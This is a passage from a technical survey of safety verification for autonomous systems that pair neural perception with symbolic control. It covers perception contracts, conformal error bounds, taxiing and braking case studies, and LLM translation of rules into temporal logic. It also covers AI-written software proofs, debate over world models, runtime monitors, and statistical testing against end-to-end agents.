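With perfect estimates, the offset would halve at every step. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 1 metre, half of that error ends up in the new offset, so when the old offset is at most b, the new one is at most 0.5b + 0.5. Starting from 3 metres, the bound shrinks to 2, then 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. It approaches 1 metre but never goes below it.

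This calculation needs no assumption about how the errors are related. Independent errors would partly cancel, so the car would usually stay less than 1 metre from the middle. The bound also covers a network that always estimates the car's position as 1 metre too far to the left, which would make the car settle exactly 1 metre to the right of the middle.

The answer would be much worse if a program ignored that the estimate depends on x, just as interval propagation ignores how quantities inside a network are related. Given only that x lies between −3 and 3 and the estimate between −4 and 4, the program would combine an offset of 3 with an estimate of −4 and calculate that the car could be 5 metres out. The next bounds would be 8 and 12.5 metres. Practical tools again use formulas to reduce the error, but they still lose some precision at each step, and the losses build up over a long run.

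The statement "the estimate is within 1 metre of the truth" is a simple perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for such a contract. First, it must allow for everything the real perception system could report, at least in some range of environments. Second, the system must stay within its safe states when the contract replaces the network in the loop. The arithmetic above proves the second condition for the car. The first condition concerns a real camera and network, and the paper acknowledges that researchers check it only against recorded data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the same idea to aircraft that land by camera.

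A contract can also require more accuracy in some places than in others. If the estimate is accurate to 0.2 metres whenever the car is within 1.5 metres of the middle, the bounds become 2, 1.5, 0.85 and 0.525 metres, and approach 0.2 metres instead of 1.

Contracts of this kind better suit systems that produce an explicit intermediate estimate, such as an offset. The offset has a true value, so engineers can measure the network's error. For an end-to-end agent that outputs only a steering command, engineers would first have to decide which commands count as correct.

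### The price of a contract that holds 99 per cent of the time

Nobody can prove that a neural network's estimate from camera images is never wrong by more than a metre, but conformal prediction can bound the error with a chosen probability. That probability has to cover the whole run. As with the shields' prediction sets, the failure probabilities of the steps add up, so 99 per cent coverage at each step guarantees only a 50 per cent chance that the contract holds for 50 steps.

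The true figure may be much higher. It would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, if the failures were independent, and could be as high as 99 per cent if they all fell in the same few runs. Without knowing how the failures are related, one can't guarantee more than 50 per cent.

If we get a 95 per cent guarantee over 50 steps by adding up each step's chance of failure, each step needs a bound that holds 99.9 per cent of the time. That takes at least 999 calibration runs, and with exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error observed at that step. Bounds like these are often so loose that the reachable sets grow until they include a crash.

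*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) adds up the failures over regions of the state space instead of over time steps. For each calibration run, the researchers record the network's largest error in each region. Conformal prediction then bounds the largest error in that region on a new run. With seven regions and an overall failure rate of 5 per cent, each region may fail in about 0.7 per cent of runs, however many steps a run has. The errors within a run can be related in any way, because the method only requires the runs to be exchangeable. The researchers prove that, with the chosen probability, the system stays inside the computed sets for the whole run.

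The benefit depends on where the boundaries between regions lie, and Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for good ones. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random divisions of the state space into boxes. In each round, it scores the divisions, keeps the better half, and replaces the rest by combining pairs of those it kept and shifting some boundaries at random. After 100 rounds, it returns the best division. The score favours tight bounds in places the system visits often and early in a run, since early uncertainty has the most time to grow. The algorithm can also give some regions a larger share of the permitted 5 per cent than others.

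The researchers tested this on two systems. The first was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels. The second was a small racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The comparison method also uses conformal prediction, but lets the error bound vary with time. Each row shows the best results of the comparison method and the regional method.

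| System | Measure | Bounds by time | Bounds by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 90 steps | total width of the reachable sets | 5.508 | 4.360 |
| Racing car, 50 steps | total area of the reachable sets | 2.469 m² | 2.456 m² |
| Racing car, 50 steps | guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.0 cm | 21.1 cm |

The sets were 21 per cent smaller for Mountain Car but only half a per cent smaller for the racing car. Dividing the space badly can also make the sets larger. With only two regions, the Mountain Car sets were far larger than with time-based bounds.

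Verification is slow. The best Mountain Car result took 256 hours, against 48 for the comparison method, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into branches, each with its own error bound. The racing car's results took about 200 hours with either method, for five seconds of driving. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the analysis must follow both possibilities whenever the direction is uncertain. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones. With at most 25 branches per step, verifying the racing car took 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance from the walls fell to 9 centimetres. Raising the limit to 50 brought the distance back to almost 20 centimetres.

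### Taxiing with a table of error rates

A contract treats every error within its bound as possible, regardless of how likely it is. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculated the probability that an aircraft guided by TaxiNet would stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted its mistakes. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, TaxiNet classified 67.5 per cent of images as "straight", 30.4 per cent as "left" and 2.1 per cent as "right". The researchers replaced the camera and the network with tables of these rates, combined the tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and analysed the result with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

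One can work out the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. According to the tables, the controller turns it right with a probability of 27 per cent and left with a probability of 12 per cent, though it should do neither. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and heading right. The controller then has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning it right again, which breaks the limit on heading. The total probability of breaking the limit within two steps is about 1 per cent, almost all of it from two right turns in a row. PRISM can do the same calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, whatever the size of the network.

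The result depends on how accurate the tables are. TaxiNet did not output a position on the right for any of the 398 images taken far to the left of the line, so the model assigns that mistake a probability of zero. Its true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but within a two-hour limit they could do so for only four steps.

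The model also assumes that the error at each step is independent of earlier errors. The researchers added a safeguard that rejects suspicious images and takes another. It rejected 18 per cent of the test images, so under this assumption the chance that ten in a row fail is about one in 30 million, but a dirty lens could easily make all ten fail.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network read the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. They used a separate table for each group to calculate the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

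| Light during the first and last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| redrawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of using a single table for all images. That table overstates the danger in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half.

Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for longer journeys. Suppose each stretch of 20 steps fails with probability at most ε if the aircraft starts it in a suitable condition, and that an aircraft that hasn't failed also ends the stretch in a suitable condition. Then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light they could use an ε of 1 per cent, which gives a bound of 10 per cent after ten stretches and 63 per cent after a hundred. If the light can change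 in any order between stretches, ε is 30.6 per cent, and the bound reaches 84 per cent after five. They warn against taking these figures literally, because their model of the aircraft is so coarse.

### How wrong may the network be?

Another approach is to work out which estimates would keep the car safe, without analysing the network itself. In the steering example, suppose the car must stay within 3 metres of the middle. When it is in the middle, any estimate between −6 and 6 metres is safe. When it is 3 metres to the right, any estimate from 0 to 12 metres is safe. At that position, the car can tolerate a 9-metre overestimate, which makes it steer further left, but a 4-metre underestimate takes it out of bounds.

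Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute such conditions automatically for taxiing in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They start by assuming that the network could report anything, then work backwards from the failures to find which reports could lead to one. Ruling out those reports gives the weakest assumption, and they prove that the whole system is safe exactly when the perception system meets it. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right and heading further right, three of the nine possible reports are safe, even though two of those are wrong. Boeing uses such conditions to help decide what to require of the network.

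The researchers say it is infeasible to prove that the real camera and network meet the assumption, so they turn the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's reports as they arrive. This gives a strong guarantee within the model, because it allows the reports to be wrong in any way and for any reason. In the model, each command has exactly one result and the starting position is known, so the monitor can in effect work out the aircraft's true position from the commands, without a separate measurement. On a real taxiway, the wheels can slip and the wind can push the aircraft, so the calculated position would gradually drift from the true one.

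Using TaxiNet's measured error rates, Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that as the journey gets longer, the probability that the network makes a forbidden report and triggers the monitor's alarm approaches 1. A more accurate network only delays this. After the alarm, the aircraft has to stop or hand over control, like the shielded agents that ran out of allowed actions.

### Keeping the network inside the proof

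Some methods do analyse the network itself. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presented an early one for agents that combine neural perception with conventional control logic. It checks properties written in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do, such as "these two aircraft can stay apart for the next five steps". The method limits the number of steps so that it can translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The standard encoding needs up to one whole-number variable per ReLU neuron at each step, or up to 3,000 for a network with 300 such neurons over ten steps, so long runs soon become difficult to verify.

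They proved that their translation is sound. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extended this line of work to systems with any number of agents by reducing the problem to one with a limited number of agents, and tested the approach on a guarding game. Manginas and colleagues point out that the 2020 method cannot verify systems that reason with probabilities.

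A program of this kind also needs a formula for the network's input, but nobody has one for the picture a camera will take from a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses an image generator instead, as do some of the competition benchmarks. The taxiing example needed drastic simplifications, which *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists. Colour images of 200 by 360 pixels became greyscale images of 8 by 16, which cut the number of input values from 216,000 to 128. A smaller network that imitated the image generator then replaced it. The perception network was also a small one made for such images, not the 24-layer TaxiNet.

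Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, report the most complete results so far, for a car that must brake before reaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another decides how hard to brake, 20 times a second. They divided the combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and starting speed (up to 30 metres a second) into 10,000 cells. With a greyscale image generator from earlier work, the researchers proved that the car stops in time from every state in 6,536 cells and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The best previous method had left 3,868 cells undecided.

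Most of the crashes would happen with any controller. In this model, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. By the same calculation, no controller could stop in time from roughly 32 per cent of the starting states.

The proofs cover runs of about 12 seconds and took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. More than half of the safe cells needed backward analysis, which traces back from a crash to the earlier states that could lead to it. The verifier allows the image to vary at every step in any way the generator permits, so the proofs don't assume that errors are independent.

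For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own generator, in which a few numbers represent physical conditions such as lighting. They have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, but have not yet analysed most of the rest. To make this feasible, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. In about ten hours of computation, they could prove 120 cells safe with the replacement and only ten with the original. But the original's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

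### What stands in for the camera

None of these proofs includes a real camera, and most don't include the perception network either.

| Study | In place of the camera and network | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | an image generator and an actual, small network | every image the generator can draw |
| Geng and colleagues | a measured error bound for each region | at least 95% of runs like those measured |
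| Păsăreanu and colleagues, Watson and colleagues | measured error rates | a probability of failure |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, with the monitor | any reports at all | every run, until the monitor raises the alarm |

Engineers can measure errors on the real network, whatever its size. But the error rates for taxiing are the same for all positions within a band 3.2 metres wide, although an aircraft at one edge may be much harder to locate than one in the middle. The regional bounds hold only for runs with the same controller, so engineers would have to collect new runs after changing the steering software.

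With an image generator, the proof can include the network, but someone has to show that the generator is good enough. Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with simulated camera images not used in training. On a common structural similarity scale, where 1 means identical, their colour generator scored 0.82 and the earlier one 0.49. They state that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a camera. An average similarity score can't provide one, because the network may misjudge the distance on a kind of image that the generator never produces, such as low sun on a wet road.

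## Who writes the rules, and what if the world breaks their assumptions?

Every proof so far has started from a finished formula and a model of the surroundings. Someone has to supply both, and a mistake in either can mean that a valid proof establishes the wrong thing. Most requirements begin as ordinary sentences in a traffic code, a machine's manual or an operator's instructions. Engineers or a language model can translate these sentences into formulas, or a program can infer rules from recorded behaviour.

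### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers who write formulas by hand often use a catalogue of patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. The instruction combines a "visit" pattern, F street_5, with an "avoid" pattern, G ¬parking_lot_2. Patterns prevent many mistakes, but few people who give instructions to robots know any temporal logic.

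Mining starts from recordings instead. A simple miner could take 1,000 recorded drives, try every rule of the form "always, if p, then not q at the next step", and keep the rules that no drive broke. It might find the rule about tired drivers. But if all the night-time recordings came from city streets, it would also keep a rule that a car must never go fast in the dark. Even a rule with no exceptions in 1,000 drives could have exceptions in up to 0.3 per cent of all drives, at 95 per cent confidence. The recordings also include drivers' habits that nobody wants as rules.

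Programs can also extract information from documents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, describes one system that turns traffic regulations into test scenarios and another that reconstructs crashes from accident reports. It recommends independently checking whatever a foundation model extracts before relying on it.

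Translation has a further difficulty, because one sentence can have two reasonable formalisations. Take "If the alarm sounds, then from that point on the machine must stay off":

- alarm → G off: if the alarm sounds at the first step, the machine is off from then on.
- G(alarm → G off): whenever the alarm sounds, the machine is off from then on.

Suppose the alarm first sounds at the second step, and the machine stays off until it starts at the third. The first formula holds because it concerns only an alarm at the first step, but the second formula is false. A factory probably wants the second, since an alarm can go off at any time. The first suits an instruction about the present, such as "if the battery is low, stay in the yard from now on". In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) gave language models worked examples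 that included a sentence of the same form, with the first formula as the correct answer.

### How accurate are the translations?

The most recent figures come from a November 2026 paper by Schön and colleagues. A translation counts as correct if a program finds it logically equivalent to a reference formula. The table gives the percentage of correct translations for three sets of English instructions.

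| Translator | Robot errands | Nested rules | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best fine-tuned small language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

For errands and rover commands, the classifier answers fixed questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested rules, the classifier chooses the formula's symbols one level at a time. It doesn't generate text in either case. It takes about a second per errand or rover command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so a robot could use it without a network connection.

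Even at 97.2 per cent accuracy, about one rover command in 36 comes out wrong. Nested rules are much harder, and many of them matter for safety, such as one that bars the robot from parking lot 2 after any visit to street 5 until it has been to house 4.

Bayat and colleagues studied what makes a rule hard to translate. In their June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68 to 69 per cent of abstract sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 63 to 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as the automaton for the correct formula grew, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reviewed only the paraphrased sentences that every model had got wrong, so their changes could not lower the scores. They rewrote 29 per cent of all paraphrases as a result, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points.

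Repeating a translation helps with only some requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 requirements, with five attempts each. On average, about 75 per cent of first attempts were right, ranging from 100 per cent for the easiest requirements to 17 per cent for the hardest. Only two of the six models translated the hardest one correctly even once.

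Checking the syntax catches few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of the system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. The system still outperformed the models it was compared with, all of which are now old.

### Catching a wrong translation

One way to find ambiguous requirements is to translate each one several times and use a solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this to 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, translating each five times. The translations disagreed for 12 requirements. One pair set different thresholds for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After the system clarified the wording, all the translations agreed. Agreement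 doesn't prove that they are right, because a model can make the same mistake in all five translations, and the clarified wording can have a meaning that the engineers never intended.

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents another method, which keeps several scored formulas for an ambiguous sentence instead of choosing one. So far, it has only been tried on a few case studies.

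Bayat and colleagues' software turns the formula back into English with fixed templates, and the user has to confirm the result before anything moves. This would catch a wrong place name or a missing "not". It might not catch the error in the alarm example, where the two formulas would come back as roughly "if the alarm sounds, the machine is always off" and "always, if the alarm sounds, the machine is always off". Few people would notice the missing "always" at the start. Showing the user the three-step trace and asking whether it should be allowed would make the difference much clearer.

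Opus 4.7 correctly translated only 48 per cent of instructions into formulas for a simulated two-wheeled robot among coloured regions, but the rest of the process is reliable once the formula is right. The software found a suitable controller for 97 per cent of the correct translations it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

### Proofs have become cheap

Proving that a program satisfies a formula used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average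 of about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude replaced these tests with proofs that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a small program called a proof kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

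In a second project, *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof without help. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor's behaviour, and people still had to guide the agent that wrote the specifications. A mistake in those lines could undermine the result, and no proof checker would detect it.

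Proofs that are easy to produce could greatly help the symbolic half of a neuro-symbolic system, because an automaton, a planner or a shield is an ordinary program with a precise specification. An AI agent could prove that the compiled code of the driving monitor enters *broken* exactly when the formula requires it, on every possible trace. This would rule out programming errors that a pen-and-paper proof about the automaton doesn't cover.

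The perception network benefits less, because nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines a pedestrian. Engineers can state other properties, such as robustness around one image. These are hard to prove mainly because of the computation required, and the search for proofs is already automatic. AI can help by writing better verifiers, as the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition shows. But no verifier can prove a false property, and most of the robustness properties of that competition's traffic-sign networks were false.

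### A valid proof of nothing

Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to prove something useless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells formal verification, gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A language model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is impossible, so the formalised version of the false claim could be proved.

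The same thing could happen to a safety proof. If the assumptions about a road contradict one another, one can prove both that the car never hits anyone there and that it always does. A solver can detect contradictions by searching for a situation that meets all the assumptions, but this search can't show whether consistent assumptions fit the real road.

Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which language models wrote formal models of existing software. The formal models were almost always syntactically valid but matched the behaviour of the real code only about 46 per cent of the time. One closely followed a published description of the algorithm but had little in common with the program it was supposed to describe. For software, engineers can reduce this problem by deriving the model mechanically from the code, but they can't do this for a road, which has no source code.

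### Can anyone model the open world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious plan for proofs about physical behaviour. It combines a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings (the world model), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Akinwande and colleagues' braking car is a small example. Its world model consists of the car's dynamics and an image generator, and its specification is that the car must stop before the obstacle.

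The best argument for the plan is that a world model only has to include everything that could really happen; it doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by between 5 and 8 metres per second every second, depending on the road. If the car always keeps a gap of 90 metres, it can stop in time anywhere in that range, so nobody needs to know the exact figure. Under the plan, engineers must also write down their assumptions, so other people can dispute and test them. Tests alone give weaker evidence, especially about rare failures.

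Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements it relies on. He argues that no sufficiently accurate models exist for the most serious threats from AI, and that at best we will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

In the braking example, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second on ice, so it would need 450 metres to stop. If the model leaves out ice, the proof fails on an icy road, but assuming ice everywhere would force the car to keep a 450-metre gap even in summer. Someone has to decide where ice is possible, then do the same for oil, gravel, worn tyres and hazards nobody has thought of yet. The behaviour of other drivers is even harder to bound.

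Anthropic's proofs also depend on a model, one of a processor and an operating system. But unlike pedestrians, processors are designed to behave as their specification says, and manufacturers test each design against it.

Supporters can reply that engineers can choose where to use a system. Fences, fixed lighting and rules about who may enter can keep a factory cell or a taxiway close to its model. AI may also make good models easier to build, as it has done with proofs. This is a good reply for restricted settings, but it leaves out much of the open world, where Dickson's objection applies.

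The plan's three components have progressed unevenly. Verifiers have improved enormously, at least for software. Specifications are improving, though nested rules still often come out wrong. World models lag furthest behind. Bayat and colleagues' robot system has all three components. One of its developers, Alessandro Abate, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal and credits funding from ARIA, a British research agency that backs this kind of work. However, the system's world model covers only a flat area with coloured regions, and the braking proofs cover only one car and one stationary obstacle in images produced by an image generator.

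On this evidence, Dickson is right about open roads today, and the 2024 proposal is right that useful proofs are possible where people control the surroundings. The October agenda similarly calls verifying unrestricted general-purpose models a worthwhile long-term challenge, but does not require it before deployment.

### Watching the assumptions

If engineers can't prove that an assumption will always hold, they can monitor it while the system runs. The October agenda builds on an established design called Simplex. A capable learned controller controls the system as long as a monitor finds that the assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, a simpler controller with proven properties takes over and, for example, stops the car, makes a drone hover or limits the speed. This handover can go further than a shield, which can replace a single unsafe action.

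Suppose the car's safety guarantee assumes that braking cuts its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, but the road allows only 3, and the monitor detects this only when the car brakes for an obstacle 90 metres away. At 30 metres a second, the car needs 150 metres to stop, so no fallback controller can stop it in time. To stop within 90 metres, it should have been going no faster than about 23 metres a second. The monitor therefore has to use earlier signs, such as the temperature or wheel slip during gentle braking, and slow the car before it needs to brake hard.

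Some assumptions can't be monitored directly. A car can measure wheel slip, but if its camera misses a pedestrian, it may have no other evidence that anyone is there. The monitor also needs thresholds, such as how much slip is too much, and these usually come from tests. The October agenda states that such thresholds are not formal guarantees. The fallback controller also has assumptions. Its proof may require working brakes or a safe place to stop.

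In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, a community agenda from June 2026, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues conclude that reliability has to be a continuing process. In their scheme, when an assumption fails during operation, it leads to new test scenarios, a revised model and new proofs. They also suggest monitoring whether the requirements themselves still suit the situation.

They call verification of a whole system at once "computationally intractable" and recommend proving properties of each part under stated assumptions about the others. The claim of intractability is hard to dispute for large systems in open surroundings, but it isn't true of every system. In the 2026 competition, nine tools dealt with all the properties of a small network that steered an aircraft from generated images.

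Because the process is continuing, a guarantee can also expire. Whenever developers update the perception network, they have to show again that it meets the other components' assumptions. The October agenda proposes limiting this work by letting developers replace a component without repeating every proof, as long as the new one meets the same contract. Both agendas are proposals and report no experiments, so it is unknown how much work this would save.

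### What has been tried

*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, with explicit rules at several levels. At the top, a scene graph and a mission planner use only symbols. Lower levels combine neural networks and rules to handle maps, sensor data and steering, under specifications such as staying at least 2 metres from obstacles. A program would mine the specifications from data, and the system would revise its own rules as conditions changed.

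They tested only a method for training a network to extract scene graphs from video, using temporal-logic descriptions of what each video showed. They report that it did better than existing methods on three datasets, but give no figures. They didn't test the mining, the revision of rules during operation or the formal guarantees. Revising rules is the hardest of these to combine with proof, because a proof about the old rules may not cover the new ones. A car would have to verify each revision before using it, possibly while driving in traffic.

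Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, flew a real drone using a controller with a "constitution", a set of explicit rules combined with uncertain information from maps and sensors. Coloured blocks stood in for regulated airspace. The drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and fly slower than 0.8 metres a second over green ones. For each position, the controller calculates the probability that the drone would comply with all the rules. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a position is over a red block and the other rules are almost certainly met, this probability is about 0.8.

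The controller also accounts for what Kohaut and colleagues call self-doubt, a learned estimate of how far the drone strays from its planned position. A network learned this from test flights at different speeds, headings and controller settings. Suppose a route passes 30 centimetres from a yellow block and the rule requires at least 10. The planned route complies, but if the drone at high speed strays more than 20 centimetres towards the block one time in five, the probability of compliance is 0.8. The planner looks for the best combination of travel time and compliance, so it may choose a longer route or a lower speed.

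The researchers compared this with an earlier planner that had the same rules but no self-doubt. Each system made 45 flights, 15 at each of three speeds. The earlier planner crashed 11 times, always at the highest speed, where it kept taking the short route between the yellow blocks. The new controller never crashed. This is strong evidence that self-doubt helped on this course, but much weaker evidence that the controller is safe in general, because 15 flights without a crash at the highest speed are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 18 per cent.

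The method doesn't guarantee compliance, because the planner weighs the rules against travel time and can accept some risk of breaking them. The method's uncertainty estimate covers errors in flying, but not errors in recognising the blocks, for which the researchers set the uncertainty in advance. The estimate also reflects the conditions of the test flights, so a damaged propeller or a gust of wind could make the drone stray further than predicted. Kohaut and colleagues suggest that a sudden drop in the probability of compliance could trigger an emergency routine, but they didn't test one.

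## Do hybrid agents outperform end-to-end agents in practice?

Because writing rules and modelling the world are difficult, advocates of end-to-end learning would instead train the agent on more data and count how often it fails. If it almost never fails, it may not need a proof. A hybrid agent may still fail often because of perception errors, even with a proof.

### The case for learning everything

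Learned agents can improve a great deal without a redesign. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), further training by trial and error raised a vision-language-action model's success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, from 48.9 to 99.0 per cent. On LIBERO's long tasks, where one might expect a planner to help most, the rate rose from 17.3 to 97.6 per cent. The trained model still used only images and written instructions as input.

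The driverless car industry has moved in the same direction. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry began with separate networks for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, which improve fairly predictably as data and computation grow.

Hand-written interfaces also discard information. In the event-detection studies, the hybrid lost accuracy when it reduced each sensor reading to one of nine activity names. A driving system might record that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb but not that she is looking at her phone. Some judgements are also hard to write down, such as how long to hold up traffic to give a cyclist more room. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy,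 as saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced its explicit modules with an end-to-end design, although the modules had been easier to debug.

### What counting failures can show

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after n trials without a failure. For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier bound of 1.5 per cent after 200 correct sequences.

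The rule works for a network of any size and does not require anyone to define a pedestrian in pixels. It also covers the whole system, including the camera, which most of the proofs leave out.

But ruling out rare accidents takes a lot of driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. To show that a car is safer than this, a company needs about 14 million miles without such a crash (3 divided by 0.21). Showing that the car is ten times safer takes about 140 million. If the limit were one failure in a billion hours, 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for 34 years.

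The method can still be used with a few failures, but the bound is higher. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure and 7.8 with three.

The bound applies only to the system and conditions that produced the data. Suppose a new software release has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash. The rule shows only that its serious-crash rate is below 0.6 per million miles, which is almost three times the human rate. Miles from the previous release help only if we assume that the new one is no worse, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

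A large fleet can collect new evidence quickly. Waymo's total was over 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million in June, so the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it could drive 14 million miles in less than a month. Until then, passengers would have to rely on other evidence, such as simulation. Waymo reviews each release before it goes on the road and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards.

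Changes in the surroundings cause the same problem. The five cities in Waymo's figures get almost no snow, so those miles can't be used to set an upper limit on the crash rate in snow. An update can also invalidate a proof, but a shield's proof still holds when the agent it guards changes.

### A planner against a learned robot

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University, compared hybrid and end-to-end agents on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a tower one piece at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A simulated robot arm played it with coloured blocks.

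The end-to-end agent was π0, a vision-language-action model from 2024, which the researchers trained further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking and none of the game. A program inferred the rules for moving blocks from them, a classical planner computed the moves, and small networks located the blocks and controlled the arm. A third agent combined π0 with a planner that specified at each step which block to pick up or where to place it.

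| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, while fine-tuning π0 on the same graphics card took 40 hours and used about 80 times as much energy. The energy comparison excludes π0's original training, which is shared among all users of the model.

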